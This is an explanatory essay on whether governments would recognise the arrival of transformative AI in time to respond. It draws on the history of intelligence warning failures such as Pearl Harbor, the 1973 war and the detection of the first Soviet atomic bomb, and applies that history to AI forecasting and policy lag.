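# Would governments recognise the arrival of transformative AI in time to respond?

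## What it means to recognise transformative AI in time

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A government that saw it coming could protect the most capable models from theft, restrict dangerous uses, or build up support for people who lose their jobs. These measures take time, and a government can start only once someone in it has noticed the need to prepare. Whether governments would notice early enough depends on institutions as well as on AI. Intelligence services have studied this institutional problem for decades, and economists face a milder form of it whenever a recession begins before the statistics show it.

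### Transformative AI and AGI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) offered the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a rough definition. It defines transformative AI by its effects and leaves open what the machines would be able to do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this and three other definitions then in use ambiguous, and split the idea into levels. At every level, AI could cause what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

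- Narrowly transformative AI changes mainly one domain, such as warfare or education. Their historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the whole economy would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, or reverses trends that people had thought permanent. This is the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

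Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI", and "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning below. Official language is often looser. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2018 White House statement that AI was already "quickly transforming American life". They also raise the possibility that the levels may not come in order, in which case radical change could arrive without the smaller changes that would have alerted people to it.

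Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. It broadly means AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects the main ones. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work" as the standard. Other researchers require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of thinking, and on their scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

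The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Either AGI or transformative AI could also exist without the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that many separate AI services, none of them a general intelligence, could together replace most current jobs. Conversely, a company could run AGI in its own data centre for months with hardly any effect outside. A government that watched only for AGI might miss the services, and one that watched only for effects on society would learn of the AGI late.

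### Three dates of arrival

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to conflate when they ask when AGI will arrive. The first is capability existence, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is operational deployment, when companies build the ability into widely used products or workflows. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

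Nobody knows how far apart the three dates will fall. In US manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment.

The date that matters depends on what a government wants to do. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to the first date. They think labour policy can wait for observable effects on jobs and wages, but that governments have to set up the programmes before those effects appear, because better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work.

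Another reason not to wait for visible transformation is that AI's course could be set well before economic statistics record a change, if it follows the pattern of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy has suggested that the revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. For security purposes at least, recognising the arrival of transformative AI has to mean recognising when the capability arrives, which is the hardest event for outsiders to see.

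### From a capability to a measure

Seven steps lead from a new capability to a government measure that does some good.

1. A capability exists. Someone has trained a model that can do the thing, whether or not anyone knows it yet.
2. The capability leaves a trace, such as a test result, a strange entry in a log, or a jump in the company's own output.
3. Someone observes the trace.
4. Someone interprets it, and concludes that it is evidence of the capability and not a fluke or a piece of marketing.
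5. Someone warns a decision-maker. A warning is a judgement about a coming threat that has reached a person who can act on it, so a worried memo that stays inside a testing team does not count.
6. The decision-maker decides what to do.
7. The measure takes effect.

*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of warning in US intelligence, describes a CIA account of the "fragile chain of warning". The chain runs from the emergence of a threat, through the collection, analysis and communication of signals, to the decision, and a break at any link can make the whole effort fail. The intelligence scholar John Gentry adds a link at the start, where officials and collectors plan what to look for. This link matters a lot for AI because the early signs mostly appear inside private companies, and officials will not see them unless somebody has arranged access beforehand.

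Analysts have usually treated a threat as capability plus intent. Proctor objects that this fails for dangers with no central intention behind them, such as pandemics and the behaviour of complex systems. Proctor adds that some threats also have no clear moment when they occur. An attack begins with an opening salvo, but people may argue for years about when a government lost control of its territory. Transformative AI could differ from the classic military case in both respects, coming about without anyone deciding to inflict it and without a clear starting point.

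### The condition for being in time

Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divides the total lag in responding to an economic disturbance into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Economists now call the first part the recognition lag. Applied to AI, it is the delay between an event and the point when those who must respond accept it as fact.

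Splitting the recognition lag into observation and interpretation, and counting the delivery of the warning as part of interpretation, gives a simple condition. A response is in time only if

observation delay + interpretation delay + decision delay + implementation delay < time available

The time available to respond runs from when the capability first exists to when a response would no longer help. The lead time is what remains of this once the warning has arrived, and governments have to decide on a response and implement it within that time. The time available differs from one measure to another. Securing a model against theft is useless once someone has stolen it, while a retraining programme may still do some good years later.

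Suppose, using invented figures, that a model acquires a dangerous ability and a response must take effect within 12 months to be useful. Officials take 3 months to notice the ability and another 3 to work out what they have seen and tell a minister. The government then needs 6 months to decide on a measure and 9 to put it into force. The whole process takes 21 months, so the measure arrives 9 months late.

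When the minister receives the warning, 6 of the original 12 months remain and nothing looks wrong, but the decision alone uses up all 6. Even if observation and interpretation had taken no time, the response would have been too late, because the decision and implementation together take 15 months. Plans made in advance can shorten those two stages.

| Delay in months (invented figures) | No plan | Decision agreed in advance | Decision and groundwork both done in advance |
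|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Implementation | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| Against 12 months available | 9 late | 4 late | 1 to spare |

The middle column reflects Friedman's point that choosing a tax change in advance removes the delay in deciding on it, but officials still have to inform taxpayers, print forms and give businesses time to adjust. The equivalent for AI would be a plan that names the right response but leaves the government to find the testers, the secure computers and the legal powers after the warning comes. The government has to arrange these in advance too, which costs money before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

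Governments may not have such plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), who leads RAND's work on global and emerging risks, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. Mitre urged the government to plan for such contingencies in advance.

It is harder to settle how automatic the plans should be. Friedman favoured automatic reactions, such as benefit payments that rise with unemployment, because they have no recognition lag. Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires for AI. Models have already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Sarma and colleagues think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts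 dispute their meaning at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They do want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI first completing a multiweek software project on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would start a review and leave the response open. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it shortens the decision delay only if the officials who hold the review already have options prepared.

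The recognition lag can in principle be negative. Friedman noted that a government able to forecast accurately could act before the need arose, but he advised against relying on this because economic forecasters had a poor record. AGI forecasters have no record to judge by, since AGI has not arrived. Their forecasts can justify cheap early preparation, but they are a weak basis for expensive measures scheduled for a fixed date.

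### Why the time available looks short

As of December 2026, there are good reasons to think that the right-hand side of the inequality is small. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and newer models have since surpassed it. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", and AI companies now publish estimates of how much of their own research AI does. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its skill at hacking. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues noted that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The usual instruments of government are slow by comparison. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment first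 published in January 2025, needed two extra updates in autumn 2025 because capabilities were advancing too quickly for its yearly schedule.

### Strategic and tactical warning

A government can receive tactical or strategic warning of transformative AI. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as notice of a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger, and it should come well before any sign of a particular incident, so that officials have time to reconsider how prepared they are. For AI, a tactical warning might be that a named company's model passed a dangerous threshold last week, while a strategic warning might be that several companies will probably have such models within two years.

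Proctor would retire the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" because some writers distinguish them by timing, some by how specific the threat is, and some by the rank of the person who receives the warning. Davis's version is still useful for AI because it ties each kind of warning to a different use. Strategic warning prompts governments to write a plan and fund the groundwork, and tactical warning can then trigger the plan.

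Officials may want to wait for tactical warning because it is clearer, but it leaves them less time to respond. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, criticises the belief across the Department of Defense that intelligence will provide clear and infallible details of how a war will begin. Even in theory, unambiguous warning comes only in the final days before a conflict. Proctor describes the same trade-off through a US military model of "decision space", the scope leaders still have to prevent or pre-empt a threat. As the threat gets closer, it becomes less ambiguous and the decision space shrinks. Proctor adds that the model wrongly assumes steady progress, when some threats develop slowly and then very fast. AI could well be one of them, in which case waiting until the evidence is clear would use up most of the time available.

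Davis compares strategic warning to a householder's precautions against burglary. Good locks, lights and an alarm limit the damage even though nobody can tell the householder which night a burglar will come. Davis cites intelligence scholars who argue that a prepared government can do better without warning of a specific incident than an unprepared government can with it.

A warning does not guarantee that a government will prepare, however. On Davis's reading of the public record, US intelligence told officials clearly and often in the months before 11 September 2001 that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. Many of the responsible officials believed the warning, but the government still did not take protective measures to match.

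## Why warnings fail: the study of strategic surprise

According to Davis, many US officials believed the warnings they received before 11 September 2001, but the government still did not prepare. Scholars have studied such cases for more than sixty years as strategic surprise, meaning a development that overturns a government's assumptions before the government has prepared, whether or not it had evidence. In the best-known cases the government did have evidence, and scholars disagree about why it helped so little. Their explanations point to different remedies. Better analysts will help if nobody could make sense of the reports, but not if a president read an accurate report and did not act on it because he had other plans.

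### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

When Japan attacked the US naval base at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American intelligence could already read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, the true signs of the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading ones. Officials received much more noise than signals, so the signals were easy to miss before the attack, though anyone could identify them afterwards.

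The events that Regan Copple recounts in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* partly bear this out. On 27 November the Navy warned of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. To protect its sources, the Navy withheld from Army intelligence in Hawaii both the warning and the news that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. The Army might have realised from either that sabotage was not the main danger. About an hour before the attack, radar operators reported a group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

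Noise does not explain everything, though, because one of the best clues was radio silence. The Japanese fleet stopped using its radios as it sailed towards Hawaii, and the naval intelligence officer Edward Layton assumed the missing carriers were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) modelled the episode and found that the silence carried considerable information. Silence is evidence of an attack to the extent that an attacking fleet is more likely to be silent than a fleet in port. The model still gave any particular attack a fairly low probability, but the possible damage was so great that the estimate might have been useful to commanders.

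The Navy had imagined such an attack. In its war games, the team playing Japan had opened with a carrier strike on Pearl Harbor, and a year before the attack the commandant of naval forces in Hawaii had warned that a war would probably start that way. In *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an article from inside the CIA, Northridge mostly blames a faulty stereotype of Japan. On this view, officials had enough clues but misunderstood Japan.

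### The Yom Kippur War: how beliefs absorb evidence

Robert Jervis gave the general form of this argument in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new information into what they already believe. This is often reasonable, since nobody can interpret evidence without some prior belief, and the established belief is usually right. One example is the story of a retired British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues predicted war every year. The official denied it each time and claimed to have been "only wrong twice".

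The same habit can make a belief almost impossible to disprove. Jervis later examined why the CIA had missed the danger to the Shah of Iran before the 1979 revolution. Analysts assumed that the Shah would crack down if the protests became serious, so they took the absence of a crackdown as a sign that the protests were not serious. Ephraim Kam found similar errors when he studied surprise attacks from the victim's side.

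The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is the standard test of this theory. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from counterattacking deep inside Egypt. This assumption, known as "the Concept", was in effect an informal list of indicators. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces, without the opening air campaign that the Concept assumed. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israel expected to see troops there. In the week before the attack, Egypt mobilised reservists and then publicly announced the release of 20,000 of them. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice, but began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

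Israel had most of the signals and explained them away, so the theory of beliefs fits this case better than the theory of noise. But beliefs are not the full explanation. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how to judge warnings, that Israeli leaders also hesitated to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

An earlier false alarm also contributed to Israel's surprise in October 1973. According to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when the danger was real.

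### Whether governments can do better

Betts concluded from such cases that the crucial mistakes are seldom made by those who collect information, occasionally by analysts, and most often by decision-makers who hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He argued that reorganising the intelligence services cannot fix this, because the evidence will still be ambiguous and leaders will still be short of time. Betts had worked briefly on the National Security Council staff, and even as a junior member he could not get through all the relevant analysis.

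The usual remedies also create problems. If analysts always present the worst case, leaders learn to discount it. If experts argue in front of a leader who isn't one, the leader has trouble judging between them. Betts also lists six reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, including a central evaluation unit and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. The United States had a counterpart to each, and US intelligence had also missed the war.

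Later events in Israel seem to support Betts. After 1973 its intelligence services introduced a "devil's advocate" system to challenge accepted views. They still dismissed Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 as "aspirational", although they had a copy more than a year beforehand.

The pessimists can also point to a longer record. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, finds that surprise succeeded every time a state attempted it in the twentieth century. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replies that intelligence services can still reduce the risk by preparing better.

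In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compares the failures with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. He finds that intelligence succeeds when tactical warning is precise and decision-makers are willing to listen to it. Leaders often say they want general strategic warning, but Dahl finds that it rarely makes them feel any urgency. According to Air University Press's review of the book, Dahl also disputes Wohlstetter's premise, arguing that the Americans lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor. They had it six months later at Midway, where codebreakers identified Japan's target and Admiral Nimitz believed them.

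The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a fair test of Dahl's theory, and both specific intelligence and receptiveness were scarce. Nobody had a report giving the date, the targets and the method. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, adds that US intelligence had not been asked to look for hijackers who would use airliners as weapons. On receptiveness, Ikani cites research showing that the administration had built its security policy around missile defence and paid little attention to warnings about terrorists. The official commission on the attacks, quoted in *Truth to Power?*, described a conventional wisdom that Osama bin Laden was dangerous but nothing "radically new", so officials could believe the warnings and still give priority to something else.

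The case does not show which factor mattered more. Some of the intelligence was also specific. The CIA had the names of two future hijackers before they entered the United States, but did not tell the FBI that they might come.

Dahl and the pessimists are partly counting different things. Gat's cases are surprise attacks by states, while Dahl's successes include a foiled 1993 terrorist plot against New York, which the police could stop by arresting people. A warning can also succeed by leading the attacker to call off the attack, which makes the prediction look false, so nobody knows how often warning works.

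Dahl and Betts could both be right, since Dahl does not promise to prevent every attack. They differ over how far receptiveness can be improved. Dahl recommends building relationships between intelligence officers and decision-makers in advance. Betts puts more weight on the psychology of leaders, which is harder to change. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts wants policymakers to set priorities and accept an occasional disaster.

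### Warnings that leaders did not act on

Douglas Borer and two colleagues found three cases in which US intelligence gave clear warning and leaders did not respond: the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam, and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In Copple's summary, presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which conflicted with the warnings. In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Stein (2024) makes a similar case about Israel in 2023, arguing that scholars have neglected leaders' political priorities.

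The warnings may look clearer now than they did then, which is Wohlstetter's point about hindsight again. In an article on Korea summarised by The Korea Society (2021), Jonathan Corrado finds that contradictory analysis undercut the warnings that China might intervene. A president who receives one report predicting an intervention and another doubting it has not received a clear warning, even if the first report turns out to be right.

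Ikani thinks that "success" and "failure" are too crude as labels for cases like these, and proposes judging a warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension is whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension is whether those people took it seriously on its merits. Each dimension is graded as a full success, a near success, a moderate mixture of success and failure, a significant failure or a complete failure. Ikani applied the scheme to Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the annexation of Crimea and Britain's warnings before the 2020 pandemic, and found that performance often differed sharply between dimensions.

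Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows why this is useful. US intelligence described the coming attack in detail and the Biden administration accepted the warning, so Ikani counts it as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments heard the American warnings but remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false US intelligence about Iraq twenty years earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by land. The warning was accurate and reached both governments, but it failed on the political dimension.

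Ikani also points out that improving a warning on one dimension can worsen it on another. A fast, simple message is more likely to reach a minister and be understood, but it leaves analysts less time to assess the threat accurately. For a government preparing for AI, the scheme is limited because it counts a warning as fully successful if leaders receive it with time to act and consider what to do, even if they put nothing into effect. A warning could get the highest grade on all three dimensions and the response could still arrive nine months late.

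### Situational and fundamental surprise

The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished two kinds of surprise by how much of a government's understanding of the world they prove wrong. A situational surprise exposes a mistake about a particular event, while a fundamental surprise exposes a mistake about how things work. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, by Wears and Webb, lists four differences that Lanir drew between them.

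| | Situational surprise | Fundamental surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Existing beliefs | The event is compatible with them | The event refutes them |
| What to watch for | People can name it in advance | People cannot name it in advance |
| Accurate information about the future | Prevents the surprise | Causes the surprise |
| Learning afterwards | Seems easy | Is difficult |

The third row is the strangest. Someone who learns the date of an expected attack can prepare for it and is no longer surprised when it comes, but a person told that one of their basic beliefs is false is shocked by the information itself and may well reject it.

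Scholars sometimes disagree about whether a surprise was fundamental or situational. Shapira, in *Early Warning Revisited*, quotes Lanir's view that the 1973 war was a fundamental surprise, because it showed Israelis that their image of their own military and social strength was flawed. Bar calls the same war situational, since Egypt and Syria were already the main targets of Israeli intelligence. Lanir bases his classification on the beliefs that the war destroyed, while Bar considers whether Israeli intelligence was already watching for the threat. Bar classes the atomic bomb as a fundamental surprise to Japan's leaders, who knew of the technology behind it but thought a bomb infeasible and did not expect the Americans to build one. Knowing about a technology is evidently not enough to prevent a fundamental surprise.

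People also tend to treat a fundamental surprise as a situational one. Wears and Webb studied a hospital whose computer systems failed for 67 hours. Staff first blamed a broken network component, which had triggered the failure. About 36 hours in, they learned that an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files years before, which prevented technicians from restarting the system. The technicians concluded that they did not fully understand their own systems, but this lesson hardly spread beyond the IT department. The rest of the hospital continued to blame the broken component, and the hospital's review produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it responded to a model that can break into banks by repairing the banks' software without questioning its other assumptions.

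### A surprise with no enemy behind it

Most of this research concerns attacks, but the CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases, distinguishes three types of surprise. Sudden hostile action is a deliberate act by a single actor, as at Pearl Harbor. System shock is the abrupt failure or transformation of a complex system without anyone directing it, as in the fall of the Shah. Tectonic transformation is a cumulative change over years or decades, such as a technological revolution. People usually know what is driving this third type of change, but they miss its scale because the effects appear in more places than anyone can watch.

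Transformative AI looks most like a tectonic transformation, although a dangerous ability could appear suddenly and someone could then use it in an attack. Governments may still be surprised by a transformation they could see coming. Encyclopedia Geopolitica's *The Geopolitical Reading List* (2026) remarks that pandemics, supply chain collapses and tariff wars are large and visible long before they arrive, yet leaders still seem surprised each time.

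In 1973 Israel could observe much of Egypt's army but misjudged what Egypt would do with it. Analysts tracking AI don't have to work out an enemy's intentions, and several companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The hard part is establishing what the companies' systems can do, and analysts have nothing as easy to count as tanks and aircraft.

Deception also matters less for AI. Jervis described intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job, but nobody is hiding the general progress of AI. Companies do keep secrets, though, and governments can mislead themselves by relying on other people's assurances. Bar gives two examples. In 1973 US intelligence accepted Israel's view that Egypt was holding a military exercise and passed it back to Israel, which took it as confirmation. Before the Iranian revolution, Western intelligence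 services trusted the Shah's secret police to tell them whether the regime was stable. Governments run a similar risk if they rely on each other's assessments of an AI model, or on its developer's.

Warnings about transformative AI are at a disadvantage because they can't give a date of attack. If Dahl is right that leaders respond mainly to specific warnings, they may not respond to most warnings about AI, which are strategic. A tactical warning about a particular model would probably cover only one dangerous ability. The attack of 6 October 1973 disproved the Concept, and the 1949 test proved that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. No comparable event would settle the argument about AI, so a sceptic could go on doubting through years of gradual change. According to the CIA's training aid, such changes often culminate in an "epiphany", an event that reveals how much has already happened.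 By then, some responses may no longer be possible.

The rest of the theory applies to AI with little change. An official who is sure that AI is mostly hype can dismiss each new result as the product of a badly designed test, much as Israeli analysts dismissed troop movements as exercises. An official who expects AGI within months can make the opposite mistake and see it in every product launch. Openness adds to the ambiguity because the important results appear among advertising, forecasts and minor improvements. Governments will still have competing priorities. Restrictions on AI could hurt an industry that a government is counting on for growth, just as mobilisation threatened Israel's economy in 1973.

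In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling blamed surprise partly on people's inability to act until they are certain the crisis is real, when it is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) applies this to United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September. Its passengers and crew fought back because they had heard about the other three planes and knew this was not an ordinary hijacking. Governments have no earlier case of transformative AI to learn from, and the nearest substitutes are breakthroughs in other technologies.

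## How governments learned of earlier technological breakthroughs

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had expected the first test to be years away, but American aircraft picked up debris from it on 3 September, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Officials expected the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, though it surprised the public. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before Western governments grasped its size.

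### The forecast of the Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical branch, thought the Soviet Union might produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 a remote possibility. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks that the projections became more precise and less accurate.

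Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little direct evidence about the atomic bomb programme, so they based their estimates on the supply of uranium. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. The analysts used the American project as a model to estimate how fast a programme could progress with so little ore.

The analysts also had a good clue that they were wrong. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts worked this out but discounted it, because a project of that size would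 need more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had. Israeli intelligence discounted Egyptian troop movements in much the same way in 1973.

Lack of attention may also have contributed. Steury counts about 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

### How the United States detected the test

People who did not rely on the forecast set up the detection system. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a financier who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a foreign atomic test. When Strauss told James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, that they were doing nothing, Forrestal replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. On 16 September Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for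 detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientists behind the American bomb, called the plan to collect debris from a thousand miles away "nonsense". He expected the particles from an explosion high in the air to be too few and too small to collect. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small instrument company, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough to catch. American bomb tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved Henriques right.

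By April 1949 weather planes were flying regular routes from Alaska with paper filters to trap particles from the air. Technicians checked the filters for radioactivity when the planes landed. On 3 September a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave a reading of 85 counts a minute. The threshold for an alert was 50, according to Northrup and Rock's insider account in the CIA's journal. Until 1 August it had been 100, which this filter would not have reached, but a second filter from the same plane read 153 and would have raised an alert under either threshold.

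This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), the editor of a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on the case. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. The staff spent the holiday weekend measuring how fast the radioactivity on the filter was fading and sending out more planes. By 16 September, 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples.

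The cause was still uncertain on 9 September, when Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent Truman a memorandum listing four possibilities: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano north of Japan had reportedly been active the day before the plane landed.

Tracerlab's chemists could tell whether the debris came from a bomb or a reactor by dating it. Splitting atoms produces a mixture of radioactive isotopes that decay at known, different rates. If an isotope halves every three days and a sixteenth of it is left, it is twelve days old. A bomb creates all its isotopes in an instant, so they all date to the same moment, whereas a reactor produces them over weeks or months. Tracerlab's dates agreed, indicating a bomb, and its estimate of the time of the explosion was wrong by only an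 hour.

Los Alamos, the government's bomb laboratory, analysed a share of the same debris. The Navy collected its own debris in rainwater from specially built roofs in Alaska and Washington. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their rain samples from Alaska were far more radioactive than a filter paper the air force sent them. The British flew their own planes into the cloud as it passed north of Scotland. A panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, reviewed this evidence and on 20 September endorsed the conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb.

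On the same day, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Burr blames the analysts' lack of contact with scientific intelligence. Secrecy could have contributed too, since Hillenkoetter's memorandum about the radioactivity had gone to very few people.

Truman's advisers were discussing whether to wait a few days for more analysis of the Soviet atomic test when a caller told them that a rumour of it would be public within an hour. The White House announced the test at once. Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, later told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible for a Soviet bomb, but the committee's chairman then read out the date it had thought most probable, mid-1953.

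### Why the detection system worked

Although the Soviet government could keep people away from the test site, the wind still carried debris over the Pacific. The Soviets soon learned how the Americans had detected the test from Kim Philby, their agent in the British embassy in Washington. Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, notes that they still could not conceal later tests in the atmosphere.

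The 1947 order came barely early enough for planes to be in the air to collect the debris. The air force had been flying its regular routes for about five months when the test took place. It had asked for $30 million to develop the system, but the Defense Department's research board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. In mid-September 1949, when the debris was already in the laboratory, the board ordered a stop to further spending on a review panel's advice. The board's chairman withdrew the order after learning what the system had just found.

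How many false alarms a warning system can withstand depends partly on how much disruption each one causes. The Israeli chief of staff lost credibility after a single false alarm in May 1973. The US Air Force had 111 and kept monitoring, because it could check a filter by taking some measurements and perhaps flying a piece of paper to California, without mobilising an army or telling the president. The false alarms also gave Tracerlab practice in the method it would need in September 1949.

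Several laboratories then confirmed the finding, which made it hard to dismiss. Los Alamos and Tracerlab both analysed debris collected by the air force, so Los Alamos could have exposed a mistake in Tracerlab's chemistry but not a contaminated sample. The Navy's rainwater and the British flights provided separate samples, which guarded against that risk.

The system still gave no warning that a test was coming. The government had its first evidence of the Soviet bomb five days after the test and was confident after about three weeks. This was soon enough for Truman's decision in early 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, but too late for any measure that had to be in place before the American monopoly ended. In 1998, American seismic stations likewise detected India's nuclear tests as they happened, but CIA analysts had missed the preparations, so US officials had no chance to warn India of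 the consequences beforehand.

### Sputnik: forewarned officials and a shocked public

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans took it as a sign that their country had fallen behind and that Soviet missiles could reach them. A congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch".

Declassified estimates largely refute the charge that the CIA failed to foresee Sputnik. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace them year by year. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they said it could do so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, but public evidence also pointed to a launch. The Soviets had announced their plans in 1955, and Begley, in *The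 Real Sputnik Story*, notes that newspapers regularly covered the programme.

Officials knew much less about the launch date. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, wrote that the evidence was too thin even to give a probability for it. The CIA also had a report that month of a Soviet scientist saying "September or October". Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled years later that her unit had known the launch window by May and that a colleague had refused to circulate it because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. Ryan and Keeley found no report of the date earlier than July, so Page may have misremembered the month. A CIA review in 1958 conceded that the agency had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

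A firm date might have changed little, because President Eisenhower did not think the United States was in a race. CIA officials had urged the government since 1954 to launch first for prestige. The administration instead chose a scientific satellite on a new rocket over an army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. Few members of Congress had heard the estimates, and Eisenhower did not reveal them afterwards. The government had received a warning but discounted its prediction about public opinion, which proved correct.

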